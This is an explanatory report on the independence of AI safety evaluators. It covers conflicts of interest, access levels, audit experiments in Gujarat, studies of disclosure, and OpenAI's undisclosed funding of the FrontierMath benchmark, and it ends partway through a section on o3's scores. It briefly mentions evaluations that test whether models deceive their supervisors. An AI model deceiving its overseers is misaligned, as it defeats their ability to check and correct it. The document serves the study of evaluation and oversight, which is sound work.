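# Independence of AI Safety Evaluators and How to Declare and Assess It

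## What independence means and the range of evaluator relationships

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (developers) test their systems for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and many also bring in outsiders to test them. An evaluator is the person or organisation that does the testing and reports the result. Evaluators typically ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people supervising it. Regulators, insurers, business customers and users rely on the answers, but very few of them could repeat the tests.

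Published evaluation results often carry a label such as "independently tested" or "third-party evaluation". The label could describe work by a university group that bought ordinary access with its own grant or by a firm that the developer chose, paid and supervised, and readers can seldom tell which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind frequently reports third-party assessment without naming the assessors. The contracts for such work are usually confidential. Yet readers need to know at least whether the developer paid the evaluator and whether the evaluator was free to disclose its findings, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) told the state's governor.

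### Terms

An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In red-teaming, testers try to get round a model's safeguards with the techniques a malicious user might use. A developer can carry out any of these activities on its own systems and organisation.

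The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" come from conformity assessment, which checks products against requirements. The first party makes the product, a second party has an interest in it as a buyer or user, and a third party is neither. This definition excludes the developer and its customers from third-party evaluation but doesn't restrict who chooses or pays the evaluator. Bommasani and colleagues instead class a developer's contractors as second parties and reserve "third-party" for evaluators without commercial or contractual ties to the developer. A firm on a one-month contract can therefore be a third party in one document and a second party in another, so the term alone is weak evidence of independence.

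Financial auditors, who have worked on the idea of independence for longer than anyone in AI, distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if their relationship with the client does not sway their conclusion, and independent in appearance if they have no ties that would make an informed outsider doubt their judgement. Under IESBA's international *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, accountants decide which ties count by considering what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude after weighing the facts. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics 2026*, which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, keeps the same test.

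Independence rules mostly assess how an evaluator's ties would appear to an informed observer, because nobody can directly observe another person's judgement. The rules therefore exclude some honest evaluators, such as one who owns shares in the developer but is scrupulous in every finding. They can also miss an evaluator who has no visible tie but softens a report in the hope of a job. Readers who don't know about an evaluator's ties cannot apply this test themselves.

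### The components of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement to choose methods and interpret results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. Independence therefore depends on several separate conditions, some concerning the evaluator's ties to the developer and others concerning control over the work.

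The first aspect of independence is ownership and governance, which covers who owns the evaluator, who sits on its board, who can replace its director, and whether its staff hold shares in the developer. Many of the people who best understand frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) hold stock in the companies that make them, and former employees of a private company cannot easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept a compromise in which a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company, but other team members may hold some if they disclose it.

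The size of an evaluator's fee matters less than how much the evaluator depends on it. Audit rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies something like 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor might struggle to stay below such a threshold because there are so few frontier developers to serve. Contingent payment, a fee or other reward that depends on the findings, is the crudest problem and the easiest to ban. Banning it does not remove the evaluator's hope of another contract, which is present in every auditee-pays arrangement, where the organisation under examination selects and pays its examiner.

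An evaluator's other business with a client can affect its independence more than the evaluation fee does. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen was both its auditor and its consultant. Brundage and colleagues put the fees at $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. If Andersen offended Enron, it could lose the consulting work as well as the audit. The consulting also meant that Andersen was checking work it had helped to design.

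Personal and career ties include friendships, former jobs and hoped-for jobs. A cooling-off period addresses the job ties by requiring a gap between working for a developer and evaluating it, in either order. Conflicts that come from an evaluator's beliefs are harder to address. An evaluator convinced that AI threatens humanity has a reason to prefer an alarming result, just as an enthusiast has a reason to prefer a reassuring one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats how to gauge political or ideological conflicts as an open research question.

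Independence also depends on who controls the work, starting with who chooses the questions and methods. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish developing an evaluation from conducting it, though they add that the boundary can blur. The distinction matters because an outside team that runs the developer's own test set can confirm a score but will miss whatever the test set leaves out.

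Control of access covers the model, the documents about it, computing power and time. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and asked separately who designed each evaluation and who controlled the infrastructure it ran on. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never scored above partial independence on their scale. This is partly because the scale counts the ability to continue without a provider's approval as independence. They still draw a useful distinction between a foundation grant, which they treat as the evaluator's own while it lasts, and free credits from a provider, which they treat as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them.

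Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published. An evaluator can have editorial control and still allow some redaction, which is the removal of information from the public version, usually at the developer's request. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable boundary. Under this proposal, the developer may redact narrowly defined sensitive material, but the evaluator makes the final decision, so that no finding is removed merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator also tells readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

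Protection from retaliation matters most to people with no contract. Developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their products, so anyone who does it risks a ban or a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a guarantee that good-faith testers will not face such penalties.

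An evaluator can be strong on some of these components and weak on others. Suppose a university group, the Harrow Lab, takes no money from a developer, owns none of its shares and writes all its own tests. The developer gives the lab access to an unreleased model for five days, under an agreement that lets the developer delete any sentence before publication. The lab is about as independent as an evaluator can be in its funding and methods, but it has almost no independence in access or editorial control. A reader who learned only that the lab worked unpaid would trust its report too much.

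### From the product team to the uninvited outsider

At present, Kalkar and colleagues write, frontier developers largely dictate what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. The answers do vary with the relationship. Individual contracts differ, but the usual terms look like this:

| Relationship | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes |
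|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Developer | Developer | Developer; the team built the system | Developer |
| Internal safety team | Developer | Developer | Developer, as part of the job | Developer |
| Internal audit | Developer's board or senior management | Developer | Board or management, by mandate | Usually nobody; the report stays inside |
| Contracted red-teamer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, often in a system card |
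| Paid outside evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, developer or both, as the contract provides |
| Unpaid invited evaluator | Developer, by invitation | Evaluator's own funders | Developer | Evaluator, developer or both, as the agreement provides |
| Government institute | Government, with the developer's consent where testing is voluntary | Taxpayers | Developer, usually by agreement | Institute, developer or both |
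| Outsider using public access | Evaluator | Evaluator's own funders | Nobody specially; the terms of service apply | Evaluator |

A product team tests what it wants to ship. An internal safety team has a different task but works for the same employer, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Internal auditors are more independent because they work outside the product hierarchy. In a well-run company they can take complaints to the board, but the public rarely hears about these complaints.

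Contracted red-teamers and paid outside evaluators may do technically identical work under different contracts. A red-teamer typically attacks the target the developer has picked and hands over the results, whereas an outside evaluator should set at least some of its own questions and sign its own report. Both have a commercial reason to keep the developer as a customer. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a third party that depends on continuing demand from developers has an incentive to produce favourable assessments.

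Unpaid evaluators who work by invitation still depend on the developer for access. If one publishes damaging findings, the developer may not invite it back before the next release, and doesn't have to cancel a contract or explain why. Government institutes have public funding and, in some cases, classified knowledge, but most still need the developer to give them access. Only outsiders using public access can start work and publish without anyone's permission, and even they can lose their accounts.

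Industrial inspection has a tidier classification, set out in the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for bodies that inspect things such as products, installations and plants. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining what it inspects, and does not belong to an organisation that does. A Type B body is a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that is involved in one or more of these ways, and inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation but need not be a separate part of it. It may inspect for outside clients too, provided it keeps inspection separate from production.

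In AI, internal safety teams and internal auditors look like Type B, and outside evaluators with no stake in the product look like Type A. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have assessed the safety of each other's systems, come closest to Type C.

The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 simplifies the classification to Type A and "Type non-A", which European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* presents as a way to reduce ambiguity. It also requires every inspection body to be impartial and makes independence a matter of category, according to *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), a notice from CITA, the international association of vehicle inspectors. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives the publication date as 27 March 2026 and the transition period as three years, so the old letters will remain in use until about 2029.

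The distinction between impartiality and independence suits AI well. An internal safety team can and should be impartial, in the sense of judging fairly, but that would not make it Type A. However, Type A status covers ownership and other business, and leaves open who selects and pays the inspector. A Type A body may be paid by the client whose equipment it inspects. The scheme also provides little guidance on access, because inspectors can normally see the equipment they examine, such as a lift.

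### Distance and access

An independent evaluator may still be incompetent, badly informed or wrong. It may lack the biology expertise to judge a bioweapons test, or it may apply a poor method skillfully. Kalkar and colleagues point out that skill in using a method does not establish that the method can support the conclusion. A developer with conflicts of interest may also report a correct result. Independence gives readers grounds to believe a report without redoing the work, but those grounds are only as good as the evaluator's competence and how much it can see of the system.

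Evaluators tend to see less as their ties to the company weaken. Brundage and colleagues write that companies assessing themselves have an insider's access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but unable to see enough to judge the risk.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including the ability to train it further. Evaluators who can use only the public product are worse off than those with any of these levels of access, because safety filters can hide what the underlying model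 can do, usage limits can keep samples too small for firm statistics, and the results come too late to affect the decision to release.

Evaluators invited by a developer may still have too little time or information to test a model well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss some dangerous abilities, and to overstate others because they lack the time to rerun a suspicious test or the context to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues add that developers update a model halfway through an evaluation, or swap in a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluators.

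Evaluators do not always have to give up distance from a developer to get good access, though. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have seen more than most private evaluators, including some internal documentation, without becoming part of the companies. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a sustained period with access resembling an employee's, are a more ambitious attempt to combine distance with access. The drawback is that very good access is itself something valuable that an evaluator could lose.

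How much of the work should stay inside the company is disputed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes the fullest case for internal testing. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers. It argues that outside assessment can complement the work of internal teams but not replace it, because those teams know their systems and how they were developed. The Forum sees three uses for outsiders. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by rerunning a test, reviewing its design or following the reasoning from results to a safety claim. In robustness assessment, they apply their own methods, including red-teaming. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity. The term "third-party assessment" covers supplementation too, although it is hardly a check, since the outsider is helping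 to build the developer's assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum goes further, allowing internal assessors to do open-ended robustness work if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues disagree. They grant that internal audit has some operational independence from product teams, but hold that on its own it falls below the threshold for independence and cannot give credible assurance. Their main reason is that a company racing for market position also judges when its own product is too risky to release. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety under excessive self-certification. They also note that pre-release testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. These findings show that internal teams overlook things, but not that they do so because the developer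 employs them. The institutes' fresh perspective or rarer expertise would explain the findings equally well.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Forum represents companies that would have to submit to outside scrutiny, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that carry out assessments or could expect more work if auditing spread. Brundage and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow question of the threshold. An internal auditor depends on the company for pay, promotion and access, and outsiders cannot tell how well the board protects auditors who report bad news. The Forum's point about knowledge still holds, and internal results are still evidence. They are most credible when they embarrass the company, as when a developer reports that one of its own safeguards failed, because the company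 has an interest in not reporting such results.

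## Experiments on who pays the auditor and on disclosing conflicts

Outsiders can seldom prove that an auditor's ties changed its findings, because they rarely know what an auditor without those ties would have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists ran with the state's environmental regulator. They addressed this problem by sending a second team to take the same measurements as the auditors.

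### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own certified audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

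The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old system. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges did "backchecks", repeating a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

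Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the backchecks found only 19 per cent. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were fabricating data, because the backchecks would have shown the same bunching if plants had tuned their equipment to pass by a small margin. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

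The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. They also reduced the auditors' understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

The improvement appeared within the same audit firms, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain it. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it directly.

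About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties if reports were accurate, because the regulator reserved closure and disconnection mainly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimated difference also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it. The researchers had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

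Because every plant under the new rules got the whole package, the experiment cannot show which part of it made the auditors more honest. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some parts to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately. The study did find some evidence about individual parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this comparison is over time and not randomised. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent backcheck elsewhere.

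*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, oversimplifies by crediting the result to greater independence. The auditors also got supervision, a much higher fee and eventually a reward for accuracy. Nobody tested what auditors do when a neutral fund pays them and no one checks their work. The regulator seems to have concluded that both independence and checking matter. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, it adopted random assignment and double-checking for the state's environmental auditors in January 2015.

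Credit rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators, since they sell judgements to large repeat clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by those companies and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with the Gujarat results, but the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the payment models at random.

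### Bias without dishonesty

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) focus more on bias that auditors don't notice than on deliberate falsification, such as inventing a pollution reading. Their moral seduction theory holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) had gone further in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, arguing that psychological research ruled out impartial auditing under the American arrangements of the time.

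*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) explains how a conflict of interest can bias even a well-meaning person, using the example of two doctors who know that treatment B pays them more than treatment A. The corrupt doctor knows that A is better for the patient but prescribes B for the money. The ordinary doctor sincerely wants what is best for the patient, but looks at unclear evidence and concludes that it favours B. Because this bias works through judgement calls, it can have the most influence where the right answer is uncertain.

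AI evaluation involves many such judgment calls. Suppose a model gives an answer that looks deceptive in three trials out of 200. The evaluator could report it as deception, dismiss it as noise, or decide the question was badly worded and rerun the test. Each choice can be defended. But an evaluator who reruns only the results that would embarrass the client will produce an overly favorable report, and may never notice. The threat of punishment for lying won't help much, because the evaluator doesn't think of the report as a lie.

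Experienced accountants seem to favour their clients. Salterio and Koch gave 144 German auditors, all with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions, a case containing outright errors and difficult judgement calls, and varied the pressure on them. Auditors with more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections to the accounts, Newswise reported. Pressure from either the client or the auditor's own firm reduced scrutiny of aggressive accounting, according to the Smith School of Business. The researchers measured affinity rather than assigning it, so some other trait may explain part of that link. We also can't tell from a small correction whether the auditor was knowingly lenient or had been persuaded, and the theory of unconscious bias depends on that difference.

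Whether evaluators misreport on purpose or are unconsciously biased affects which remedies work. The Gujarat auditors improved quickly once honesty paid better, as expected of people who had been misreporting on purpose. A bonus for accuracy might also make a sincere but biased evaluator more careful, but wanting to be accurate is not enough to remove a bias the evaluator cannot see.

### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

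*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) points out that most policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, some of them entirely. Disclosure is supposed to lead readers to discount the advice by a suitable amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in the laboratory and found that disclosure can make matters worse.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details. In one experiment, 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that its value lay between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because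 they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to only some of the estimators.

Another experiment, with 261 participants, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust the advice. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The results below show the estimator's average pay per round.

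| | True average | Incentives aligned | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice | $18.16 | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimate | $18.16 | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: estimator's pay | n/a | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: advice | about $190,400 | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimate | about $190,400 | about $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
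| Houses: estimator's pay | n/a | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers with a conflict inflated their advice more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators became more sceptical, but not sceptical enough. For the houses, disclosure raised the advice by about $19,000 but the estimators' discount by only about $14,000, and the estimators' earnings fell by more than a third. For the coins, individual guesses scattered more widely under disclosure, and the typical error grew from $5.14 to $6.69. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this.

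Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may raise the figure strategically because they expect estimators to discount it, or they may feel licensed to exaggerate because estimators have been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both. In Loewenstein and colleagues' summary of the results, people judged misleading advice less unethical after a disclosure, which supports the second explanation. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was more mixed. Many advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group toned their advice down for fear of seeming obviously biased.

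Readers discount too little partly because a number is hard to forget once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that the person who supplied the figure was trying to push their answers up, or down. The suggested figures swayed the students, and the warnings made no significant difference. Readers also can't calculate the right discount, because they may know that an adviser gains from a high answer but not how much, if at all, the adviser inflated it. Some readers even take disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the advice more.

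Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers with a conflict of interest recommended the worse of two lotteries. 52 per cent of people took the advice when the advisers did not disclose the conflict, and 81 per cent took it when they did, even though disclosure made people trust the advice less. People were reluctant to refuse because it might imply that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure eased when they chose in private or learned of the conflict from someone else. The pressure probably matters little to a stranger reading a published evaluation, but more to a regulator whose staff meet the evaluator every week.

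### Experiments with other results

At least one later experiment, in which advisers estimated the number of dots on a grid, also found that disclosure increased advisers' bias (Medical Xpress, 2014). Other researchers have found conditions that weaken or reverse this effect. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when investors could punish bad advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminded advisers of the norms of their setting, so it reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was self-interest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, reran the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can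 backfire and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker reply that the favourable experiments made cheating unrealistically easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's design, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback often showed that advice outside that range was a lie. Church and Kuang's system always penalised bad advisers when an investor chose to impose sanctions. Real clients rarely learn the truth so clearly. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a stake in this argument, but the objection is sound. It applies strongly to AI evaluation, where nobody can look up the correct answer afterwards.

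The original experiments have a related weakness. Cain paid advisers separately for their private estimates, which for the houses averaged between about $200,500 and $204,000 whatever the incentives. The advisers whose reported figures averaged $255,394 privately believed something close to $204,000, so they were mostly exaggerating on purpose. The experiments on both sides are therefore better evidence about deliberate exaggeration than about evaluators who believe their own reports. The case that disclosure fails for sincere evaluators rests largely on reasoning from other psychological research.

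### What carries over to AI evaluation

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, so they don't show how far a developer's money shifts a safety finding. Comparing published results doesn't show this either. OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI reported different scores for the same model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but differences in test settings could cause such a gap without any bias. Measuring the effect properly would require an experiment similar to the one in Gujarat. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to be paid by the developer or from a pool, give them all the same version of the model and the same amount of time, and have another team repeat a sample of the tests.

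The incentive to please a paying client almost certainly carries over to AI safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some developers still pay their own evaluators. Anthropic, for instance, pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, more of them wanted the new work than the researchers could use, and any of them could take a water sample. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and a team that understands biological weapons cannot replace one that understands computer intrusion. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which seems right for AI. They also note that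 auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but say American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. Even if evaluators were paid centrally, they would still depend for access on what Kalkar and colleagues call the goodwill of a small group of companies.

The backchecks in Gujarat depended on settled measures. Both teams used the same procedures to measure the same pollutants against a legal limit, so a large difference between their readings was evidence of misreporting. Methods for evaluating AI are still maturing, and two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A bonus for matching the second team might then reward conformity more than accuracy. Narrower results, such as test scores, are easier to check. If the developer keeps a copy of the version tested, another team can put the same questions to it and compare scores,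 which is simpler than remeasuring a chimney after its emissions have changed. But repeat tests alone may do little while the developer still chooses the evaluator, since lenient evaluators would keep winning contracts.

Accurate reports also changed what the Gujarat plants did because the regulator had a record of cutting off electricity and water. A truthful AI evaluation will have a similar effect only if a regulator, insurer or customer is prepared to act on it.

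Disclosure is still worth requiring, because readers cannot discount for a tie they don't know about. Cain expects disclosure to help experienced repeat readers, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, far more than ordinary consumers. In AI, it would therefore help regulators and insurers more than the people who use the products. Even experienced readers will do better if they have other advice to compare. When Cain, Loewenstein and Moore gave people advice from two advisers, only one of whom had a conflict, people put less weight on the conflicted advice. But they did this well only when both pieces of advice arrived together, each labelled to show whether the adviser had a conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An evaluation paid for by an AI developer would therefore be easiest to judge alongside an evaluation of the same model by someone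 without that tie.

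## The FrontierMath benchmark and its undisclosed funder

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a fixed set of mathematics questions for comparing AI models. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement six weeks later, on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its new model, o3. A month later, Epoch explained that OpenAI also owned the questions and had most of the answers.

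### How the funding came out

Epoch designed FrontierMath to be far harder than existing tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and earlier models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. The problems were new and unpublished so that they could not have been in the models' training data. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and had to keep the problems out of emails and shared online editors.

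According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI became the sponsor after Epoch had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI. In the fifth, the authors thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". A contractor on the project, writing under the pseudonym meemi, estimated that they posted that version about seven hours before the o3 livestream. "Support" could mean anything from free access to a model to the whole budget, and Epoch had not yet explained who owned the problems or who could see them.

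Those facts emerged because the contractor meemi published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. Meemi objected that many mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some but not all of them about funding from an AI lab, and had never named the lab.

Some contributors had guessed who the sponsor was. One of them, commenting on another LessWrong post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, thought from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. This mathematician drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and was later glad to have stayed. But meemi was sure that others would have refused to take part if they had known that the sponsor was an AI company. The contractor also pointed out that many people accept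 lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI.

Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for it before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. Besiroglu at first said the contract barred Epoch from disclosing both the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later clarified that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The public was therefore uninformed because of a term that OpenAI controlled and Epoch had accepted, but Epoch alone was to blame for not telling every contributor that a company was paying.

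### Who owned the questions and who could see the answers

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, so it kept editorial control over the scores it produces. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI had its own copy of the test and could run it at any time.

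The terms changed as Epoch added problems. Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems, and *Open Problems* is a separate benchmark of unsolved mathematical questions.

| Problems | Ownership | What OpenAI received |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the original 300 | OpenAI | Problems and solutions |
| About 50 of the 300, held out | OpenAI | Problems only, under the terms published in January 2025 |
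| Tier 4: 28 of 48 unpublished problems | Commissioned by OpenAI | Problems and solutions |
| Tier 4: the other 20 | Commissioned by OpenAI | Neither |
| *Open Problems* (2026) | Epoch | Programs that check answers, on sale to anyone |

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept this promise. A written promise would have been no easier to check, although breaking it would have carried more legal risk. Even an honest company might break such a promise by accident, since developers do not always notice when a test question enters their training data.

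The promise also didn't cover using the benchmark to guide model development, which worried critics most. Developers improve models by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise test scores. A company with its own copy of a good benchmark can test every experimental version on it, and its models may get better at that benchmark without training on any of its questions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide any of the development of o1 or o3. In response, meemi conceded that, if so, spreading a rumour to the contrary had been wrong, and added that OpenAI had the problems for only a short time before announcing o3.

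One sceptic on LessWrong argued that the access gave OpenAI little advantage, because it could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set of problems. This is a fair answer to people who feared that FrontierMath would speed up OpenAI's research, but it doesn't address the concern of readers who had assumed, when they saw the score, that the benchmark was independent of OpenAI.

Epoch's safeguard was the held-out set. If a model did much worse on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen, that would suggest access had inflated the main score. But the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its result. Besiroglu's first reply read as though the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it.

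The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the planned set an illusion, because OpenAI would still see the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, just as Epoch could. Romer is right that this design cannot rule out deliberate cheating, but it gives some protection against carelessness, because solutions that OpenAI never held cannot accidentally end up in its training data. Buying the solutions would also require everyone involved to keep quiet.

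*FrontierMath Tier 4* allows a rough check for cheating, because Epoch AI did not give OpenAI the questions or solutions for 20 of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of the 20 held out and three of the 28 that OpenAI had. It therefore did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. The numbers are too small to exclude a modest advantage from access, and they concern a later model than o3.

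### Two scores for o3

At the December launch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could score over 25 per cent on FrontierMath when it used a lot of computing power. Glazer believed the figure but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test.

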